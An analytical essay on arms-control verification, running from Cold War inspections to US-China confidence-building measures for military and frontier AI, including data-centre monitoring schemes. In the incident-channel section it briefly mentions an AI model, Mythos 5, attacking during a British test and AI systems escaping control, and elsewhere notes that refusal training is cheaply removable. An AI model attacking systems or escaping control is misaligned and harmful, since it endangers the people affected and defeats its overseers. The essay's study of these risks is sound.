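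Their model can be put in a simplified form. Suppose a country that secretly builds a weapon pays *k*, succeeds with probability *q* in a given period, and gains *G* if it succeeds. Success reveals the violation. If the attempt hasn't yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability *p*. A country whose violation comes to light loses the benefits of the agreement, *S*. It complies if

*S* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*] ≥ *qG* − *k*.

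With *q* = 0.2, *G* = 30, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, the state complies when *p* is at least 0.375. If it could safely allow enough access to raise *p* to 0.6, any arrangement that put *p* between 0.375 and 0.6 would work. If its weapons factories held so many other secrets that it could safely raise *p* only to 0.3, no arrangement would work.

Countries can limit weapons without exposing other weaknesses when they don't need inspectors. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft, because checking factories would have revealed too much. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspectors, and the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, and at one Soviet factory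 the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s in the same way. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons programs and protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman reject Duelfer's suggestion that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

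The Stockholm rules fit the argument well because they let inspectors watch troops in open country but kept them out of sensitive buildings. The fences and baggage searches of 1988 also fit well. The long dispute over seismic stations fits less well. A seismometer hundreds of kilometers from a test site reveals little except explosions and earthquakes, and the Soviet government was willing to accept some, so the risk to security was small. The main obstacle was that American officials wanted to keep testing. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides would gain from a limit they could verify, but many of these officials didn't think a ban would be a gain.

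Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers why adversaries negotiate at all before considering how to enforce an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic. It doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider essential, and says Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. In the numerical example, a country that expects punishment for only half of detected violations would comply only if *p* were 1. The claim that Washington overlooks violations fits the test ban poorly, though, because Washington spent most of the 1980s alleging violations on weak evidence.

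### Whether openness changed minds

Much of the political change came before the tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls them a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections after deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. President Reagan's public view of the Soviet Union had also changed before any Soviet scientist saw an American test. Asked at the Moscow summit in May 1988 whether he still considered it an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". The foreign ministers signed the agreement on the experiment at the same summit.

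In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman agrees that political change matters but argues that trust doesn't have to come first. Her data include about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that upheaval inside a rival country makes close monitoring more attractive because observers become less sure of their old opinions. In September 1987, when the missile treaty was nearly finished, Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

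Inspections are also more likely to change an observer's mind when the observer is uncertain. Suppose a benign government is three times as likely as a hostile one to accept an inspection and pass it. After a passed inspection, an observer who began with a 0.1 probability that the government was benign would raise it to 0.25, which probably isn't enough to change policy. One who began at 0.5 would raise it to 0.75. Gorbachev's reforms may have moved some Americans from around 0.1 toward 0.5, and the inspections could then have moved them further.

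The historian Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers used arms control in general during the Cold War to contain challenges to their joint dominance. They feared these challenges could lead to war between them. On this view, they could cooperate without either thinking better of the other's intentions.

The best evidence that openness itself changed beliefs comes from the people who took part. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American physicists rather than the measurements. Wade said the experiment made it much easier for American scientists to help their Russian counterparts after the Soviet Union collapsed. But he also recalled that the Americans found the Soviet scientists better than expected and concluded, "We ought to worry more." These recollections come from people who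 were proud of the project, and they could have come to like a rival's scientists without trusting its government.

The participants' friendships outlasted the political thaw. American and Russian officials celebrated the experiment's 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* reports that by the 30th anniversary both governments were silent, but Russian veterans of the experiment still wrote to their American colleagues.

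## Confidence-building between states on military and frontier AI

A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed exchange of information, notice or access between states that makes each less afraid of attack without limiting its weapons. The Stockholm rules on army exercises, a Cold War example, gave states the right to inspect a rival's exercise at 36 hours' notice. For AI, governments have so far agreed mostly on principles and further talks, and no public agreement gives a rival a comparable right.

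### What governments have promised

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they meet these commitments.

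The declaration isn't legally binding, and each government decides what information is appropriate to disclose. It calls for military AI that can be audited, but the auditors are the country's own defense personnel, so a government with hidden aims could endorse it with almost no risk of discovery. China hasn't endorsed it, but few governments like to adopt a rival's text. At the conference in The Hague where the United States launched the declaration, both countries joined a vaguer call for responsible military AI.

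The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this request. A year later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

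The Lima statement is narrower than the clause Washington had dropped. An AI system could report an incoming attack, recommend a response and leave a president four minutes to decide, and the decision would still be a human one, as the statement requires. Neither country can check how the other's command system works, and neither is likely to allow such checks, since a rival who learned how launch orders are transmitted might learn how to block them.

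The promise may well be sincere anyway, because leaders rarely want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which is why the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. But a government can want to keep control of its own weapons and still be hostile to other countries, so the promise is weak evidence of how China and the United States intend to treat each other.

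### An alert channel without published rules

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest. The Geneva channel disappeared when the US administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

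Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more specific agreements. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides established an AI dialogue, scheduled its next exchange for November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by" November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

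Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has published a definition of an incident, so nobody can accuse either of failing to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a rival could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. The Hugging Face incident and Mythos 5's attack during a British test show that this could happen. If the victim in either case had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack.

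How much an alert should reassure its recipient depends on when it arrives. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington calls it an accident only after Beijing complains, that is weak evidence, because an attacker would often say the same. If Washington would say this after 80% of accidents and 60% of attacks, the probability of an accident rises only from 0.5 to 0.57.

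An alert that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is much more informative. An attacker would seldom warn its victim while the attack was still working. If Washington would send such a warning after 40% of accidents and 4% of attacks, the probability of an accident rises to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04) ≈ 0.91.

If a government issues no warning, the probability that it is honest falls to 0.38. Many honest governments would also stay silent, because an early warning reveals that a country's AI escaped control and gives clues about what that AI can do. The two governments could make warnings more common by agreeing not to publish them or use them as grounds for sanctions, but neither has announced such a rule.

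### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments meant this, it would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons.

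China's account of the same meeting is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more at the meeting, but outsiders should treat the military promise as an American claim until Beijing confirms it.

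Even Bessent's version leaves the important terms undefined. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Human involvement could mean choosing each target or approving a plan that a thousand drones then carry out on their own, and a rival watching the drones couldn't tell which had happened.

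It is also unclear whether a formal round of the dialogue took place in November or whether the alert channel is working. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI.

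### Proposals for telling a rival more

Researchers had suggested fuller exchanges well before the two governments resumed talks. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement to keep American and Soviet warships from provoking each other at sea. They also suggested that militaries mark autonomous vehicles, keep them out of certain areas and promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans.

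*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, presents the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers the large general-purpose models that companies build, and suggests crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises and attempts to break models, and shared test data. AI companies could carry out many of these without waiting for a treaty.

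The table covers the main proposals, along with two that later writers have emphasized: notice of tests, and monitoring of chips and data centers.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | How a government with hidden aims could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of military AI tests | When and where a test will happen, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack | Announce harmless tests and run the others in simulation |
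| Shared incident reports | What went wrong and how the host responded | Report only incidents the rival already knows about |
| Marking autonomous vehicles | Whether software or a person is in control | Change the marking, or switch control after the rival has seen it |
| Joint testing of models | How one model behaves on agreed tasks | Bring a model it doesn't plan to use |
| Monitoring chips and data centers | How much computing a country does, and perhaps what kind | Build a secret data center |

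Most of these evasions would be easy, but the measures would still help two governments that both want to avoid an accident. A captain who knows that an approaching boat has no crew can give it more room. The government that owns the boat usually wants the captain to know, though it might lie about the boat during a war. Marking uncrewed boats therefore helps prevent collisions in peacetime but is poor evidence of what either navy intends.

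Joint testing could mean sharing methods or sharing models. Bessent's planned exchange of best practices appears to involve methods, which reveal much less than models do. If American testers explain how they check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, Chinese developers can run a similar check without disclosing the result. That might make Chinese models safer, but Washington would learn nothing about them unless Beijing chose to tell it.

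### Why a model is harder to inspect than a missile

An inspector who counts 20 missiles today can be fairly sure there won't be 200 next week, but an AI model is a computer file that can be easily copied and hidden. DeepSeek-V3, at about 700 gigabytes, fits on a single ordinary disk drive, so its owner could delete one copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another. Running the model for millions of users still takes large numbers of chips, which are much harder to hide.

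Military AI can run on the same chips that hospitals and online shops use. A missile factory has few civilian uses, but a single data center could both translate documents and plan air strikes. To rule out military work, an inspector would have to see much of the civilian work too, including trade secrets and private data. Governments may also treat a rival's companies as part of its state. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Beijing could therefore see an American laboratory's refusal to admit outsiders as a decision by the US government.

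The owner can also change a model after showing it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the model's files can undo that training cheaply. A digital fingerprint would prove that a file was unchanged, but not that the military was using it. Nuclear test monitors had an easier job in this respect, because a state that exceeded the explosion limit couldn't alter the record its test left.

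### Checking what a data center did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is one of the more detailed answers to these problems. It describes six largely independent ways states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, without exposing the work itself. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

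In simplified form, checking with devices on the network cables would work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a rule, for example that nobody trains a model above a certain size without a safety test. Each declares its large data centers.
2. Inspectors attach devices to the cables that connect the chips. These record fingerprints of the data passing through, which inspectors can't read but the host can't later alter.
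3. The host declares what work each group of chips did, and sets aside the code and data needed to repeat it.
4. Inspectors choose pieces of this work at random. A secure group of computers that both governments trust repeats those pieces and compares the results with the fingerprints.
5. The secure computers report only whether the results matched and whether the work followed the rule.

Suppose the host hid a forbidden project in 1% of the declared work. If inspectors checked *n* random pieces, and a check of a forbidden piece always exposed it, the detection probability would be

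*p* = 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 0.63 for 100 pieces and 0.95 for 300. Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat more than a small part of the work, and they would learn almost nothing about the permitted projects. The arrangement would reveal roughly how much computing took place at each site, which the host might still prefer to hide.

The cable devices can't detect a data center that nobody declared. A government that faces a detection probability of 0.95 at its declared sites and 0.1 at a secret one will use the secret one. In the worked example, a government with hidden aims accepts any inspection when its chance of being caught is below 0.3. The arrangement therefore depends on how well spies, satellites and whistleblowers can find secret sites.

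How easily a state could hide a computing cluster depends on the cluster's size. If each advanced chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew less than 3 megawatts, which a large factory could conceal. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 130 megawatts, and someone would probably notice the power lines. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a site too small to matter today may matter in a few years.

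Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies the plan requires. The monitoring devices would also be tempting targets, because a rival that secretly altered one could steal the models passing through it. Each government would therefore want to inspect the devices.

### What an American promise of restraint would have to show

These checks concern what a country is building now. Patell and Guest consider a more difficult case, in which AI gives one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every important dispute indefinitely. They think this may not be possible. But a rival that expected the United States to gain such an advantage and use it to threaten the rival's survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

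A restrained United States would have to convince the rival of two things. The AI systems that the rival knows about must be unable or unwilling to help destroy other countries, and there must be no dangerous systems that it doesn't know about. Patell and Guest suggest several steps that American officials could take soon:

- Have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
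- Appoint military and political leaders with a record of caution about force.
- Stop using an exemption that lets the Pentagon tell only a few legislators and their staff about some of its most secret programs, at least for weapons derived from AI.
- Require the president to consult Congress before attacking another state, including through covert action.

Each step would give Beijing something to watch, but a determined president could get around any of them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider more drastic mechanisms. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It might build weapons that work only after an enemy strikes, or systems that automatically disable American military assets if America strikes first. Patell and Guest think it very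 unlikely that the United States would accept these today. Keeping chips abroad is also risky because a host that can seize them might be able to copy the models on them.

### Why paying a price may fail

If the United States were certain to gain a decisive advantage, spending money on reassurance wouldn't reveal its intentions, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend as much as a restrained one. The aggressive government would have more to gain from avoiding an early war, since it would expect to dominate other states later. In Spence's model, by contrast, schooling signals ability because less able workers find it harder.

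A penalty for breaking the promise works differently. In the paper's model, an aggressive government gains *V* by exploiting its advantage but then pays *m*, so it keeps its promise only if

*m* ≥ *V*.

A commitment can make a country less dangerous without being evidence of good intentions. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 units and would lose 20 units' worth of reputation by breaking a promise not to pursue it. It would break the promise and come out 80 ahead. A penalty of 100 would be enough to stop it. Aggressive and benign governments would then both make the promise, so the promise would not show a rival which type it faced, but the rival would be safe from either.

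Penalties that large are hard to arrange. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a country that dominated them might not care. Money set aside as a guarantee could become trivial if powerful AI made the country that pledged it vastly richer. Patell and Guest also worry that a rival would expect American leaders to become more aggressive as domination came within reach, even if it believed the current leaders were sincere.

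### How uncertainty helps, and how openness can reduce it

Real governments don't know whether AI will produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it first, or whether the United States would use it against them. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes reassurance much easier, since the United States may only need to keep a rival's fear below the level at which the rival would attack.

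In their model, the rival compares the cost of a preventive war with the harm it would suffer from American domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the war would cost it 20 and domination 100. It attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above

20 / 100 = 0.2.

In this example, a rival attacks if it puts the risk of American domination above 0.2. If it is sure the United States will gain the advantage and sees a 0.5 chance of abuse, it attacks unless American restraint lowers that chance to 0.2. If it gives the United States only a 0.3 chance of gaining the advantage, it puts the risk at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and has no reason to attack. Even if it thought the chance of abuse was 0.8, it would put the risk at 0.24, and Washington would only have to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below about 0.67.

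Openness can also increase a rival's fear. Suppose American officials show Chinese experts a new system and its safeguards. The safeguards lead the experts to lower their estimate of the chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage from 0.5 to 0.4, but the system is so impressive that they double their estimate of the chance that the United States will gain one, from 0.3 to 0.6. The risk of domination, as they see it, rises from 0.15 to 0.24, and a rival that had been willing to wait would attack. Patell and Guest raise a milder version of this problem when they warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest such weapons were coming.

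A government that wants to reassure a rival should therefore prefer measures that reveal its controls without advertising its capabilities. Consulting Congress before a first strike does this, whereas demonstrating an advanced model advertises capabilities.

### How Chinese writers see the talks

Chinese officials and scholars have generally supported dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security center, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. He thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. The Tsinghua center also points out that neither country would benefit if AI made it easier for small groups or individuals to misuse biology.

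Xiao Junyong's *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, warns that AI is moving quickly into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. After the September visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use their AI dialogues well and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology, The New Indian Express reported in *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

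China gives up little by supporting talks. A country that is behind in a technology has more to learn from an exchange, and an agreement might slow the leader down. A Chinese government that sincerely feared accidents and one that mainly wanted time to catch up would both find it attractive to express support. Chinese scholars' proposals are more informative when they name specific steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, parallel exercises and agreed definitions of risk, because observers can later see whether China takes them.

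Some Chinese commentators doubt American motives in turn. Asia Times (2026) described a view in Chinese state media that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cited reports that trade negotiators now coordinate AI matters on both sides, and predicted that the dialogue would lean toward export controls. This has at least partly happened, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade consultations in September. Trade negotiators meet often, which makes this channel more durable than the one in Geneva, but they may be tempted to bargain over safety information as they would over tariffs.

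### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on September 8, two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. *Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost.

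Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, so a company can break its contract by using this common method. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

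If the accusation is true, some Chinese companies broke their suppliers' terms to compete more cheaply. That doesn't show that they or their government plan to harm anyone, but it does give Americans a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would respect limits on how they used information from a joint test.

How far the risk of distillation justifies refusing to share information with China depends on what the Americans would share. Distillation requires a large number of answers, which Chinese companies can collect from models already on sale, often without anyone's help. Withholding an incident report would not stop this. Descriptions of testing methods also contain little to distill. The danger is greater with unreleased models and with the raw text of a model's reasoning, which METR received when it examined four American companies. The same access would give a Chinese evaluator excellent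 training material, so an American developer could refuse it even if it had nothing discreditable to hide.

China has its own reason for secrecy. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A benign Chinese government might therefore refuse to let anyone count its chips. The count would show American officials either how far the controls had set China back or how many chips had got around them, and they could use either finding to tighten the controls again.
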